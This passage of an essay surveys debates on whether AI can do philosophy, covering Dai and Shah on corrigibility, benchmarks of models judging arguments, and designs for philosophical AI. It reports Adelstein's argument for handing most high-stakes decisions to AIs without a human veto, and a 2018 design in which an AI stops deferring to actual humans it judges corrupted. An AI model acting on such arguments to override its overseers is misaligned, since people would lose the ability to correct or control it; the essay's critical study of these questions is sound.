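Dai replied that caring isn't enough, because AIs might corrupt the overseers' values, deliberately or by accident. Shah was unsure what to do about deliberate corruption, but saw it as a problem of incentives that better policies might solve. He expected overseers to know about the danger of accidental corruption and tell their AIs to be careful, which a corrigible AI would try to do.

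Dai's objections to this were mostly about who the overseers would be and what they would know:

- Companies compete for customers, so their AIs may end up obeying ordinary users, many of whom won't be careful.
- If AIs obey the companies instead, the people in charge will have tremendous power, which may corrupt them.
- In a fast-moving world, an AI will have to ask its overseer about many things, and the questions themselves may change the overseer's values.
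- An overseer may want to avoid risks without knowing how.

Shah hoped overseers would hold most of the power, and that governments would stop users from seriously harming others. He agreed powerful overseers were a problem, but thought the remaining difficulties would exist without AI and that AI could help with them. For example, an overseer could ask the AI to help develop a theory of how questions corrupt people, and tell it to hold back dangerous questions until the theory was ready.

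Shah also asked whether the same objections applied to the routes Dai preferred, since people who try to solve metaphilosophy can be corrupted too. Dai thought they did not. An AI that understood philosophical reasoning, or could consult idealised versions of its users, might be able to undo the damage later, while an AI that only follows its users would have only their changed values to go by.

Shah eventually removed the optimistic sentence from his summary because he didn't have good arguments for it, though he remained optimistic. Dai didn't object to people working on corrigibility. He mainly didn't want such a confident endorsement to discourage them from looking at the alternatives.

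### Can a poor philosopher solve metaphilosophy?

Shah then suggested that if solving metaphilosophy is so useful, the overseer and a corrigible AI could solve it together. Dai answered that solving metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem. If people have made little progress on it by the time AI reaches human level, he argued, AI probably won't be able to help them much, because an AI that is bad at philosophy can't be expected to discover how to be good at it.

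Shah saw two ways to read this. It might mean that AI won't be able to solve metaphilosophy if it is very hard. That could be true, but it would be true whether or not anyone works on metaphilosophy today, so it isn't a reason to start. Or it might mean that AI won't be able to help *because* people neglected metaphilosophy beforehand. That would be a reason to start, but Shah saw no argument for it. People could tell a corrigible AI that they cared about the problem and hadn't had time for it.

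Dai supported the second reading by arguing that current neglect might shape future AI. The most obvious way to use machine learning to speed up philosophy seemed risky to him, and nobody had proposed a better one. Developers might also widen the gap between technology and philosophy by spending far more on technical skill, which customers would pay for, than on philosophy. Without early work, people would have to either accept this gap or use risky methods to close it.

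The problem is less circular than Dai's short statement of it suggests. Humans also began doing philosophy without a theory of philosophical reasoning, and they still found faults in their own decision theories. A beginner can become an expert if they can recognise at least some improvements. Yudkowsky had made a similar point about his own proposal in 2004, when he wrote that one "cannot bootstrap from a vacuum" but thought that a satisfactory starting procedure could be good enough to find the best one. AI doesn't start from a vacuum either. Matthew Adelstein's 2026 essay *Can AI do philosophy?* rates current models' philosophical answers above those of most undergraduates and below those of doctoral students.

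Dai's more serious worry was that people wouldn't be able to recognise the improvements. He accepted that AI might develop philosophical ability for the same unknown reason that humans did, and that things might therefore turn out well. But he asked how people who hadn't solved metaphilosophy would know whether an AI that seemed to be helping was leading them astray. Shah's arguments don't remove this problem, because an AI could obey every instruction, sincerely try to help and still offer an impressive but wrong theory of philosophical method.

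This gives people a reason to work on metaphilosophy now, even if AI will do most of it. They might learn enough to judge a proposed solution, much as a patient who can't perform an operation can learn enough to choose a surgeon. But it doesn't follow that they have to solve the problem themselves before building powerful AI.

### Letting AI make the decisions

Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, goes further than Dai. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), he argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, rather than only help people with philosophy and leave the final decisions to them.

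Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts about AI, calls this a decision-handoff in *Types of Handoff to AIs* (March 2026). One of his examples is an imagined army of superintelligences in 2028 that formally obeys a human committee but makes nearly all the important decisions. By contrast, *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* explains that in a trust-handoff, AIs become able to harm us and we trust them not to.

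Adelstein gives three reasons for a decision-handoff. The first is that developers can aim for virtue when they train an AI, whereas evolution didn't select humans for virtue as such. The second is that AIs will become much more intelligent than people. The third is that technology may advance too fast for humans to keep up with the decisions it requires. He wants the AIs to keep revising their moral views in response to arguments, because he thinks permanently fixing present human values would be as bad as if the ancient Egyptians had fixed theirs.

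The moral stakes, as he sees them, come from questions on which reasonable theories disagree enormously. Population ethics asks how good it is to create new people. On one view, totalism, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's wellbeing. On a critical-level view, an extra life improves the world only if its wellbeing exceeds some level $c$. If $w_i$ is the wellbeing of person $i$, the two values are

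$$V_{\text{total}} = \sum_i w_i \qquad\qquad V_{\text{critical}} = \sum_i (w_i - c)$$

If a trillion people have lives worth 1 each and $c$ is 10, the value of their world is plus one trillion under totalism and minus nine trillion under the critical-level view. Filling space with such people would therefore be extremely good or extremely bad, depending on which view is correct.

Adelstein hopes that reflective superintelligences would find the right theory if there is one. If there isn't, they could negotiate a compromise between the theories that people would hold on reflection, as a parliament does between parties. He guesses that this compromise would achieve less than 10% of the value of the best world, and that a world nobody steers towards any moral goal would achieve less than 10% of the compromise's value.

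His argument depends heavily on these guesses. If the unsteered world is worth 1% of the best one and failure is worth nothing, handing over decisions is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 1%. But if failure would be as bad as the best world is good, the chance has to exceed 50.5%. Adelstein puts the odds at about 60% that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. The chance that any particular handover would succeed would also depend on how well people built and tested the AIs.

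He doesn't want to hand over power to AIs yet. He thinks people should first have strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming. The AIs should also have shown that they are very intelligent, that their preferences are stable and change only for good reasons, that they are unwilling to lock in their values, and that they make good decisions in lower-stakes work such as running a company. They should also be better at philosophy than the best humans, which he suggests checking with tests and surveys of professional philosophers.

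Adelstein argues against keeping humans in charge with AIs as advisers, because he expects people to ignore the advice that matters most. Many people who conclude that eating meat is wrong go on eating it, and people would probably ignore an AI that urged drastic action to help wild animals. He compares a human veto to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. The comparison assumes what Dai doubts. We know that Carlsen is better than a beginner because he wins, but we have no similar record of who is right about population ethics. A survey of philosophers would show which AIs impress them, but philosophers themselves disagree about most of the questions. Adelstein also proposes asking the AIs whether there are objective moral truths, once people have some assurance of the AIs' philosophical ability, which makes that assurance even more important.

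Critics may also object that humans would lose their say. Adelstein replies that most future minds will probably be digital, and that letting only humans hold power would disenfranchise them. One way to hand over decisions would be to give digital minds political rights, since they would then outnumber human voters. He also suggests a bargain in which humans keep control of the solar system while AIs decide how to use the rest of the universe. His reply depends on digital minds having interests that matter, which is one of the unanswered philosophical questions. If they have none, the bargain would give nearly all of the universe to beings that can't benefit from it.

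Some objections would remain even if the AIs decided well. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka argues that leaving high-stakes decisions to AI can degrade human dignity even when the AI always agrees with human experts. Her argument concerns roles that already carry obligations to others, such as judge, doctor and citizen. A defendant may be entitled to another person's judgment, and a judge who passes the case to a machine also gives something up. Adelstein thinks it plausible that democratic participation matters only for its results, and that even if it matters in itself, the stakes are high enough to outweigh it.

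Another danger is that a handover can't be reversed. If it happens early, Adelstein wants a legal process that would let humans take power back. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* adds that AIs might return power themselves, for example if they noticed that their own values had gone wrong, so people shouldn't dismantle their institutions in the meantime.

Dai has a similarly low opinion of human judgment but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, he argues that people are too flawed to build or oversee powerful AI safely, or to serve as the standard for its values. He also argues that nobody and nothing should be able to permanently derail their slow improvement. Adelstein had argued a month earlier that leaving power with humans isn't a safe default either, since they have locked in harmful institutions for very long periods.

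## Whether philosophical ability comes with general intelligence

Anyone who wants AI to help with philosophy, or to take it over, needs to know how good at it AI will be. Making AI good at science may also make it good at philosophy. Or AI may advance quickly in science and technology while remaining mediocre at philosophy, giving people powers they don't know how to use well. Which of these happens depends largely on how different philosophy is from other subjects, a question philosophers were debating long before anyone asked whether machines could do philosophy.

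### Williamson's case that philosophy is an ordinary science

Timothy Williamson, a former professor of logic at Oxford, rejects exceptionalism about philosophy, the view that it differs from the sciences more deeply than they differ from one another. In *Is Philosophy a Science?*, a lecture for the centenary of the Royal Institute of Philosophy, he blames much of the confusion on the word "science". It can mean natural science, with experiments, measuring instruments and tested predictions, or more broadly any systematic, critical inquiry based on evidence. People wrongly conclude that because philosophy isn't a science in the narrow sense, it isn't one in the broad sense either. But nobody thinks mathematics lacks rigour because mathematicians rarely do experiments. History is another example, though a hardline defender of natural science denied that it is really a source of knowledge when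 Williamson told him that anyone who wants to know what happened at the Battle of Gettysburg should ask a historian and not a physicist.

Williamson argues in *Armchair Philosophy* (2019) that although mathematicians have proofs and philosophers mostly don't, every proof starts from first principles that nobody has proved. Bertrand Russell had hoped to derive mathematics from self-evident laws of logic, but by 1907 he had concluded that we believe the first principles because we can see that their consequences are true. Williamson calls this abduction, or inference to the best explanation, in which we believe a few simple principles because they explain many facts that seemed unrelated. Physicists argue for fundamental theories in this way, and he thinks philosophers can too.

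Some subjects, such as knowledge and morality, are too messy for simple principles without exceptions. Williamson recommends studying them with models, which are precise descriptions of simplified cases. For example, biologists who wonder why species have two sexes and not three can write down rules for reproduction with three and calculate what goes wrong. Philosophers have similarly built mathematical models of what people know about one another's knowledge, which computer scientists and economists now use. Williamson thinks philosophers underestimate their progress because they look for new laws, when much of the progress in biology also consists of better models. He adds in the lecture that philosophers of language and linguists often work on the same questions, so it would be strange if only the linguists were making progress.

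Williamson calls the belief that philosophy is special a "somewhat narcissistic delusion". He applies this even to people who think philosophy is specially bad, since self-hatred is also a form of self-obsession.

This is a good defence of philosophy's respectability, but it helps less with the questions that worry Dai, because Williamson's best examples of progress come from the parts of philosophy closest to mathematics and linguistics. Even an excellent model of who knows what doesn't settle how many boxes a player should take in Newcomb's problem. When an audience member asks about scepticism, Williamson also concedes that doubt is like a medicine from a doctor who says a little is good for you and too much will kill you, but doesn't tell you the dose. Chemists need to doubt their assumptions too, but they can often judge from failed experiments when to start and from successful ones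 when to stop.

### What would follow for AI

The April 2026 LessWrong post *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* applies Williamson's argument about human disciplines to machines. If philosophers' methods largely overlap with those of scientists, an AI that can use scientific methods should be able to use philosophical ones too. And if philosophy advances through small contributions from thousands of people, without needing rare visionaries, developers could set many copies of an AI to work on separate parts of a problem. The post's author wanted this view to be heard but thinks, without much confidence, that Dai is more likely to be right.

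Dai wrote in 2023 that people seem to use different methods in science and in philosophy, and that it would be a suspicious coincidence if the same AI techniques worked equally well for both. Under the April 2026 post, he repeated his older point that mathematics and science have partial formalisations and philosophy has none. He thinks this is because we understand the nature of mathematics and science much better, which also lets us make faster progress in them ourselves and build AI that is good at them. Anyone who holds that philosophy is just one more science has to explain why we understand it so much less well.

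Dai's challenge is strongest for mathematics. Because logicians have defined exactly what a proof is, a computer can check each step, and developers can reward an AI for every proof that passes. The natural sciences have depended much less on formalisation. Scientists made discoveries for centuries without Solomonoff induction, which no computer can run, and they find out that they are wrong mainly by measuring things. So philosophy's main disadvantage may be a lack of feedback more than a lack of formalisation. Williamson could reply that historians can't rerun the Battle of Gettysburg either. But historians can still find new evidence, such as a letter that settles who gave an order, and it is hard to imagine what evidence would settle Newcomb's problem.

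One commenter on the April post proposed a different reason to treat philosophy as exceptional. The commenter argued that physicists and geometers agree on definitions of their basic terms and then work from them, whereas philosophers must also study how people divide the world into categories, using categories themselves. Another participant replied that every science relies on words and concepts that may be misleading, so the difference is at most one of degree. That seems right, but a large enough difference of degree would be sufficient for Dai's argument.

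Another commenter thought philosophy was distinctive because people easily get stuck in wrong answers, since contradictions are harder to spot than in mathematics and there is no empirical feedback. The commenter's example was someone who admitted that one-boxers get more money in Newcomb's problem and still defended taking two boxes. Others replied that this is not a conclusive argument against two-boxing. Their disagreement over a supposedly obvious mistake supports the commenter's general point better than an undisputed example would have.

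A more ambitious objection in the same discussion was that formalising philosophy first requires understanding thinking, which in turn requires understanding consciousness. This may be true of a complete formal theory, but it is too strong as a prediction about what AI can do, because developers have built AI that proves new theorems without settling whether it is conscious or really thinks.

### An ability that evolution never selected for

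Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog, argues that philosophical ability might arrive with superintelligence, as it did with human intelligence. Humans evolved a general capacity to reason because it was useful, and later used it for philosophy, even though getting Newcomb's problem right had not helped their ancestors have more children. Developers who want AI to think clearly about important subjects have a goal much closer to philosophical ability than what evolution selected for, so Adelstein expects them to do better than evolution did.

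Williamson suggests how this could have happened. People assess an imaginary case in philosophy by judging what would be true if it were real. Williamson sees no reason to think that this uses a different part of the mind from judging whether the left or right path would turn out better. Creatures that have to choose between options need to make such judgments fairly reliably. On this view, skill with thought experiments is a by-product of skill at planning. AI agents also have to plan, so they might acquire skill with thought experiments in the same way.

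A skill can exist without being reliable on the questions philosophers care about, but Adelstein argues that humans do know many things they can't check, such as that stars which have receded beyond the visible universe still exist, and that the universe didn't begin five minutes ago with fake signs of age. He thinks philosophers have also learned some less obvious truths, for example that logical positivism, which tied the meaning of a statement to the possibility of verifying it, is false. A sceptic might say that we seem to have moral knowledge only because our own attitudes make moral claims true. Adelstein replies that this couldn't explain how anyone knows about the nature of time. He adds that if our attitudes did settle moral questions, the task would be easier for AI, because it could study what we would care about in different circumstances.

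Perhaps some philosophical problems require experiences that AI lacks. A mind that has never felt pain may be unable to understand what is bad about it. Adelstein expects AI to pick up most human intuitions from human writing, and notes that current models agree that pointless, intense pain is bad. This is weak evidence that they understand why, because a model that had learned only what people write about pain would give the same answer. If AI can't learn these intuitions from text, he suggests building conscious AIs to do the moral reflection. But the builders would then need to know which AIs are conscious, and that is one of the philosophical questions they wanted AI to help answer.

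A more basic weakness of the analogy with evolution is that it relies on one case. Only a species that can do philosophy would ask how it came by the ability, so the fact that we have it is little evidence of how often intelligence produces it. Dai's idealised agent with a universal prior also shows that a mind could be superb at prediction without questioning its own foundations. But today's AI systems have little in common with that agent. They learn from vast amounts of human text, including a lot of philosophy, and can already produce objections to their own arguments on request.

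Adelstein thinks philosophical ability may or may not come with general intelligence. Better reasoning may only make a mind's beliefs more consistent with one another, in which case a mind that starts from the wrong intuitions will end up with beliefs that are consistent but still wrong. He is more confident that AI could do philosophy quickly, because millions of copies could work on it without having to wait for experiments to finish, as scientists do. But without experiments, the copies would also have fewer chances to discover that they are all wrong.

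### Able to reason well, and disposed to

Carlsmith divides the problem of building AI that does human-like philosophy into capability and disposition. The AI must be good at the kind of philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection, and it must actually reason that way when it decides what to do. He expects capability to arrive eventually without special effort. For example, he thinks a superintelligence facing a difficult question about manipulation would know how people would extend their ethics to the case, but he worries that it wouldn't care.

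Carlsmith's first claim is close to true by definition, since an AI that is better than humans at everything is better than humans at philosophy. Dai worries about the period before then, when AI may be superhuman at engineering but still mediocre at philosophy. Carlsmith grants that the timing could matter a lot. People will use earlier systems to work on safety, and those systems may need philosophical skill before it would develop on its own.

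He gives two tentative reasons why disposition might be harder to instil in philosophy than in other subjects where answers are hard to check. The first is that those other subjects have workarounds. For example, nobody can yet grade a forecast about the distant future, but developers can train an AI on shorter-term forecasts, or on old ones whose outcomes are known. Ethics has no such outcomes, because even when philosophers come to agree on something, nobody can check whether they were right to. The second reason is that human ways of extending moral concepts may be peculiar to humans. If there is an objectively good way to judge whether a new technology is safe, an AI may learn it from training in many different fields, but it has no such reason to learn our way of deciding what counts as honest.

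An AI's philosophy doesn't have to match human philosophy perfectly. Carlsmith imagines an AI that values "schmonesty" and extends it to new cases by "schmilosophy", which are slightly alien versions of honesty and philosophy. Such an AI might behave honestly in every situation that matters. The differences become dangerous mainly in borderline cases, such as subtle manipulation, where a small change in either the concept or the method can change the verdict.

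The distinction also makes tests harder to interpret. If an AI gives a shallow answer to a philosophical question, it may be unable to give a better one, or its training may have taught it to flatter the user or to avoid questioning widely accepted ideas.

### The comparison with drawing hands

In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, Dai suggested that future AI might be excellent at science and bad at philosophy, much as an image generator he used in January 2024 produced beautiful landscapes and malformed hands. He thought the two problems had similar causes, but that hands would be much easier to fix.

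| | Hands | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|
| Good examples are scarce in the training data | Yes | Yes |
| Much of the relevant data is unhelpful | Yes | Yes |
| The subject is a small part of the training data | Yes | Yes |
| People can quickly produce more good examples | Yes | No |
| People understand the principles involved | Yes | No |
| People can easily tell whether the AI is improving | Yes | No |

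AI-generated hands did get a lot better, but in a later comment Dai reported that leading models still couldn't count fingers. Shown a picture of a hand with eight fingers, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all counted ten, and ChatGPT 4o counted twelve. Those models are now old, and a comparison between hands and philosophy can't establish much. But two points in the discussion of Dai's post make the comparison more useful than it first appears.

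The AI researcher John Wentworth suspected that the AI's landscapes were just as bad as its hands. People notice a wrong hand at once, but few would notice a river drawn where it couldn't flow. Dai answered that no human artist who could paint such landscapes would get the number of fingers wrong, so the AI's abilities did differ from ours. Wentworth agreed about the artist but thought the comparison still relied on how good the pictures look to humans. If he is right, philosophy resembles the landscapes more than the hands, because a bad argument in fluent prose can look fine to nearly everybody. This weakens another commenter's reassurance that people would easily notice if AI was bad at philosophy and wouldn't trust it with power, just as they wouldn't employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics.

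Developers were also slow to respond. Someone who had worked on image generators recalled that his group had noticed the problem with hands by 2020 and released a set of hand images that June. Once image generators became popular, bad hands were probably the most common reason users rejected a picture, and he was still surprised at how unwilling developers were to collect such data. So the flaw lasted for years, even though every customer could see it and developers knew how to work on it. Customers can't see most flaws in philosophical reasoning, and developers have less idea how to fix them.

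The commenter who expected people to notice also asked why AI wouldn't learn philosophy by default from existing books and from human ratings of its answers. Dai replied that he was uncertain about most such questions, and that the uncertainty itself left a lot of room for risk. This is a reasonable case for caution, but it would need evidence to support a prediction that AI will be bad at philosophy.

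### Early tests

In an early experiment, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and his colleagues trained a version of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on the works of Daniel Dennett, and asked people to tell its answers from Dennett's own. According to *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of language models in research, the imitation was convincing, particularly to readers who weren't specialists, though professionals could detect subtle differences. The experiment is a limited measure of philosophical ability, because Dennett had already done the thinking, and a model can imitate his answers without being good at philosophy.

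Decision theory allows a more demanding test, because many questions about it have right answers even though theorists disagree about what to do. In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and several co-authors published a dataset of questions on Newcomb-like problems. Such datasets separate questions about capability from questions about attitude. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gives examples of both. One capability question is whether Alice, who is about to play a version of Newcomb's problem in which she can see into both boxes, should wear a sleep mask. Answering it requires working out how not seeing the money would affect her choice, and therefore what the predictor expects. One attitude question is whether an agent should cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with an exact copy of itself, which evidential and causal decision theorists disagree about.

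Suppose the models that score highest on capability mostly favour one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. This would not establish that one-boxing is correct, because those models might also have been trained on more text from LessWrong, where one-boxing is popular. Most academic specialists favour two-boxing, so a model trained mainly on their work could be just as skilled and favour two-boxing.

Attitudes still matter in practice. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* measures how similar two models are by how often they give the same answers to decision-theory questions. Two models that answered at random would agree about 34% of the time. The paper finds that signals of similarity can induce models to cooperate. An AI deciding whether to keep an unenforceable bargain needs to judge how closely the other party's reasoning matches its own and what follows from that.

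Anthropic (2026) has since included a larger set of this kind, DTBench, in its Conceptual Reasoning Index, a combined measure of how well models reason about such questions. DTBench has 407 capability questions, most of them by Oesterheld, about situations in which somebody predicts the model's behaviour or the model deals with near-copies of itself. Another 130 questions cover attitudes, and Anthropic sensibly leaves them out of the index. A perfect score would therefore show that a model can work out what each theory implies, but not whether it can choose between them.

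### Can models recognise a good argument?

In the most informative public test, models judge arguments. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, start from the idea that people who disagree about a philosophical conclusion can often agree on whether a particular objection is any good. They collected 951 critiques of 442 texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory, the philosophy of mind and AI safety. Experts rated each critique on how central the point it attacked was to the text, how much it weakened that point, whether its claims were correct and how clear it was, and gave it an overall score between 0 and 1.

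One of the texts is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts. The first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and the second is that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique of this argument is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Claude Opus 4 gave this critique 0.9. The three experts gave it 0, 0 and 0.05, because the first premise only reports a belief, which Aunt Dahlia could hold whether or not Bertie ought to marry anyone. The experts gave nearly full marks to a different critique, that the moral claim is hidden in the second premise, because saying that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true means endorsing her moral beliefs.

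To score the models, Cooper and colleagues compared pairs of critiques of the same text. If a model ranks the pair in the opposite order from the expert, it loses the difference between the expert's two scores, and if it calls a tie it loses half of that. For example, a model that prefers a critique the expert scored at 0.2 to one the expert scored at 0.9 loses 0.7. These are some average losses, where lower is better:

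| Judge | Average loss |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| o3-pro | 0.083 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.158 |
| Random ratings | 0.173 |

The best models of 2025 had a bit less than half the loss of a judge that rated at random, while GPT-3.5 was barely better than chance. Within each company, newer and larger models usually did better, and the overall order resembled rankings of general ability. We would expect this pattern if philosophical skill comes with general intelligence.

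Another result supports Dai's view. Having models reason at length before they answer has brought rapid progress in mathematics and coding, but it hardly helped in this test. Claude Opus 4.1 improved from 0.090 to 0.086, while Claude Sonnet 4 got worse, from 0.098 to 0.112, and both changes are small compared with the statistical uncertainty. Cooper and colleagues guess that developers train this kind of reasoning mostly on problems with checkable answers, and that it doesn't carry over to conceptual questions. If so, at least one major source of AI's technical progress does little for its philosophical ability. However, the researchers used a plain prompt, and found that giving a model some worked examples could make it reason more thoroughly and avoid some of its mistakes.

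Human experts were still ahead. A second measure is based on how far a judge's ratings differ from those of Emery Cooper, the main rater, so lower scores are better. On the 209 critiques that both Cooper and Oesterheld had rated, Oesterheld scored 0.139 and GPT-5 scored 0.208. Two other raters beat GPT-5 by similar margins. The researchers concluded that the top models were getting close to experts.

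The expert raters compared their scores for a sample of 52 critiques and spent seven or eight hours discussing them. In the end they agreed closely on almost all the critiques, including the strength of some whose conclusions they disagreed about. Three large disagreements remained, one of them about how compelling a thought experiment was. Encouragingly, this suggests that people can check parts of philosophical reasoning without first settling the answers. But the group was small, and Cooper supplied about two thirds of all the ratings. A group of Wittgensteinians might have agreed just as closely on different scores.

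The researchers acknowledge other weaknesses in the dataset. Critiques by models are mostly weak, and the long ones by the researchers are almost always strong, so a model could score well by recognising a writing style. The researchers also noticed that models sometimes make a correct point, apparently by accident, and then show that they haven't understood it. A commenter on Dai's post about hands had described something similar in music. Software that separates a recording into its instruments works well on human music, but with AI-generated songs it produces tracks that sound obviously wrong, even if the whole song sounded fine.

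Other tests from 2026 measure related abilities and tendencies. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models understand theories about the nature of law and can apply them to legal reasoning. These theories matter in practice because two judges who hold different ones may decide the same case differently. Philosophy Bench mostly measures models' moral leanings. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* reports that Grok 4.2 carried out ethically charged requests that other models refused, and did so with little moral reflection. OpenAI's GPT-5 models had the lowest rate of outright mistakes, at 12.8%, but largely avoided moral language and deferred to what the user wanted. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its ethical approach the most when instructed to reason about duties or about consequences. These results bear on Carlsmith's distinction because,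 if a sentence of instructions can move a model from one moral theory to another, its knowledge of the theories is weak evidence of which one it will act on.

### The gap between technical and philosophical progress

AI's recent progress in mathematics has been much easier to see than any progress in philosophy. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, June 2026) reported that the best model had solved six of ten new research-level problems, though top mathematicians were still ahead.

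Nobody can point to a similar result in philosophy, but this doesn't prove that AI is falling behind there, because humans have the same gap. Mathematicians solved many of Hilbert's problems while philosophers were still arguing about Russell's, so we would expect an AI that was equally good at both subjects to have more to show for its mathematics. To find out whether AI is worse at philosophy than its mathematics would suggest, one would have to compare it with human experts in both subjects on tasks of similar difficulty, and nobody has a common scale of difficulty for the two. The subjects are also scored differently. A correct proof earns full marks even if no expert could have found it, whereas tests in philosophy ask models to apply known theories or to agree with expert judges. A model that was better than the judges would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them.

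The evidence doesn't fully support either side. In 2025, experts judged arguments better than the best models did, and longer reasoning helped the models little. But general improvements in AI also improved its judgment of arguments. No one has yet measured how fast that judgment is improving compared with AI's general abilities. Nor has anyone measured any AI's ability to notice a fault in a theory that everyone had accepted, which is what impressed Dai about the history of decision theory.

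Those who expect a widening gap mostly rely on an argument about incentives. Customers pay for code that works, and developers can check automatically whether it does, so companies invest in technical skill and get fast results. The finding that longer reasoning didn't help gives some support to the claim about checking. The claim about demand is plausible but less clear, because lawyers, editors and scientists will also pay for an AI that finds the hole in an argument, and a company whose agents negotiate with other agents has reason to care about their decision theory. But customers are unlikely to pay for the right answer to a question in population ethics, since they couldn't tell whether they had received it.

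In January 2024 Dai complained that more people were visibly working on how AI draws hands than on how it reasons about philosophy. That has begun to change with Anthropic's index and the other tests of the past two years. The *AI Philosophy Competition*, which closed on 31 October 2026, invited essays on any philosophical topic, provided that AI did most of the writing and entrants explained their methods. The judges include the philosophers David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves, and the prizes total $11,000, including $5,000 for creative methods. The results, due at the end of January 2027, will show whether AI can write an essay that impresses good philosophers. That is harder than imitating Dennett, but philosophers have often been impressed by essays whose conclusions they rejected.

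## Proposed ways to build AI that reasons well in philosophy

Some researchers have proposed ways to build philosophical ability into AI deliberately, or at least to get trustworthy philosophical answers from it, rather than wait to see whether the ability emerges with general intelligence. Each proposal needs a standard of good philosophy, and most of the difficulties come from finding one.

### Writing the method down

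To build a white-box metaphilosophical AI, researchers would work out what people do when they reason well about a philosophical problem, state it precisely enough to program, and test the program on problems whose history they know. In the comments on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai adds that researchers may have to describe what people should do, which could differ from what people do now.

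A written method is attractive because critics could examine it line by line. In cryptography, people are free to invent new ciphers but shouldn't protect anything important with one until experts have spent a long time trying to break it. Dai thinks people should scrutinize new philosophical ideas the same way before building powerful systems on them.

Only parts of such a method exist. Logicians have defined proof, Solomonoff induction describes an ideal predictor, and Ruthenis has a partial definition of a good concept. Ruthenis would start by formalising the algorithms people use to break a subject down into concepts, but nobody has written them down. There is also no rule for inventing cases like Newcomb's problem, which produced much of the progress in decision theory.

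The final check is the weakest step. Suppose a team had tried this in 1955, the year after Savage published his theorem. They would probably have built in the formula for expected utility, since it looked like settled knowledge. Their program could have reproduced every accepted result in the field without examining which kind of probability the formula referred to. The team could have avoided this by letting the program re-evaluate its formulas, but they would have had to specify how, which is the part of philosophy people understand least.

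### Learning from what philosophers write

One proposed approach is imitation, which doesn't require a theory of philosophy. Developers would train a model on books, articles and debates until it could continue a discussion as a good philosopher would, then run it faster and for longer than any philosopher could work.

Dai's objection comes from his three-part model, in which philosophers propose ideas, judge them and change how they think as they work. An AI might learn to judge ideas, because philosophers have left many examples of arguments they accepted or rejected. Learning to propose important new ideas would be harder because there are far fewer examples. Decision theory had perhaps a dozen ideas that changed the field from Pascal to counterfactual mugging, and each was unlike the ones before. Changes in how philosophers think would be harder still to learn, since they leave almost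 no written record.

A commenter on a LessWrong post by Ben describes the same weakness in current systems, which learn much less from each example than a person does and make up for it by training on far more.

Developers might rely on judgment alone, by training a model to rate arguments as philosophers do and then having a computer search for the arguments with the highest ratings. Dai finds this tempting and thinks it might work, but he sees no grounds for confidence in it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every billion possible arguments include one real breakthrough and a thousand fallacies that the model rates just as highly. A philosopher who compares their own ratings with the model's on a few hundred arguments will probably never see one of these fallacies, so the model will seem reliable. But a search through billions of arguments for the top rating will nearly always return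 a fallacy.

Copying the whole philosopher would avoid this problem, but the developers still couldn't tell when the copy was good enough, because two reasoners can agree on everything they have discussed so far and settle on different answers a century later. Philosophers could help by recording more of their thinking, including abandoned drafts and commentary on why they changed their minds. Developers would then have data on some of the thinking that is now hidden, though people often can't say what changed their minds.

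### Consulting idealised people

An AI could also take its answers from people in better circumstances than ours. Dai imagines some of the best philosophers and AI researchers working in a safe and productive environment, with good rules for how they treat one another and no deadline. They could hand the work over to another reasoning process if they decided that was wise. These people might exist only in simulation, or only in the definition of the AI's goal. Dai hasn't worked out the details but doesn't expect them to be hugely difficult. He was replying to a commenter who doubted that anyone could specify a process they would be completely confident in.

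A safe environment, such as a pleasant virtual village, protects people from manipulation and bewildering events, but it doesn't give them better instincts about unfamiliar questions. In one of Dai's examples, a player discovers that a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. The player has to work out whether it is acceptable to shut the game down, whether saving it first helps if they never plan to resume it, and whether it matters that an identical copy is running on another computer. Always keeping the game running isn't a safe answer, because it could waste resources that might do more good elsewhere.

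They would have more time, which does help. One commenter answered Dai's questions with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's principle that the great wrong is to irreversibly destroy a unique store of knowledge and experience. Dai replied with a case in which one creature can read the mind of another that is suffering terribly with no end in sight. Under the principle, the first creature should keep the second alive for its informative experiences and give no weight to its suffering. The two of them found this fault in only a few comments, though Dai still didn't know the right answers to his questions. A group with centuries to spare might find many more faults.

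Idealisation could also distort people's judgment. Another commenter would often trust real people in a difficult situation over idealised people reasoning about it from a distance. Someone replied that the idealised people could choose to have any experience they thought would improve their views. But they might refuse a horrible experience, such as waterboarding, even if they needed it to understand what was at stake for somebody else. They might also guess that they were in a simulation and behave differently, or put their own interests ahead of those of the real people they were meant to represent.

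Working out what such a group would conclude is probably impractical for an early AI, because it would take too much computing power. In 2018 Dai suggested a hybrid design to get around this:

1. The builders define the AI's final goal by what idealised humans would value in reflective equilibrium.
2. They give the AI a hint that, for now, it can serve this goal by learning from actual humans.
3. If the AI becomes powerful enough to work out the final goal directly, it stops depending on actual humans. Even if their values have been corrupted by then, the damage need not last.

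The danger comes when the AI stops depending on actual humans. The people it overrules can't tell whether it has correctly worked out that they are corrupted or has made a mistake. If they can stop it, so can people who really are corrupted, and the design loses its main advantage. If they can't, any error in the original definition becomes permanent.

### Models that check one another

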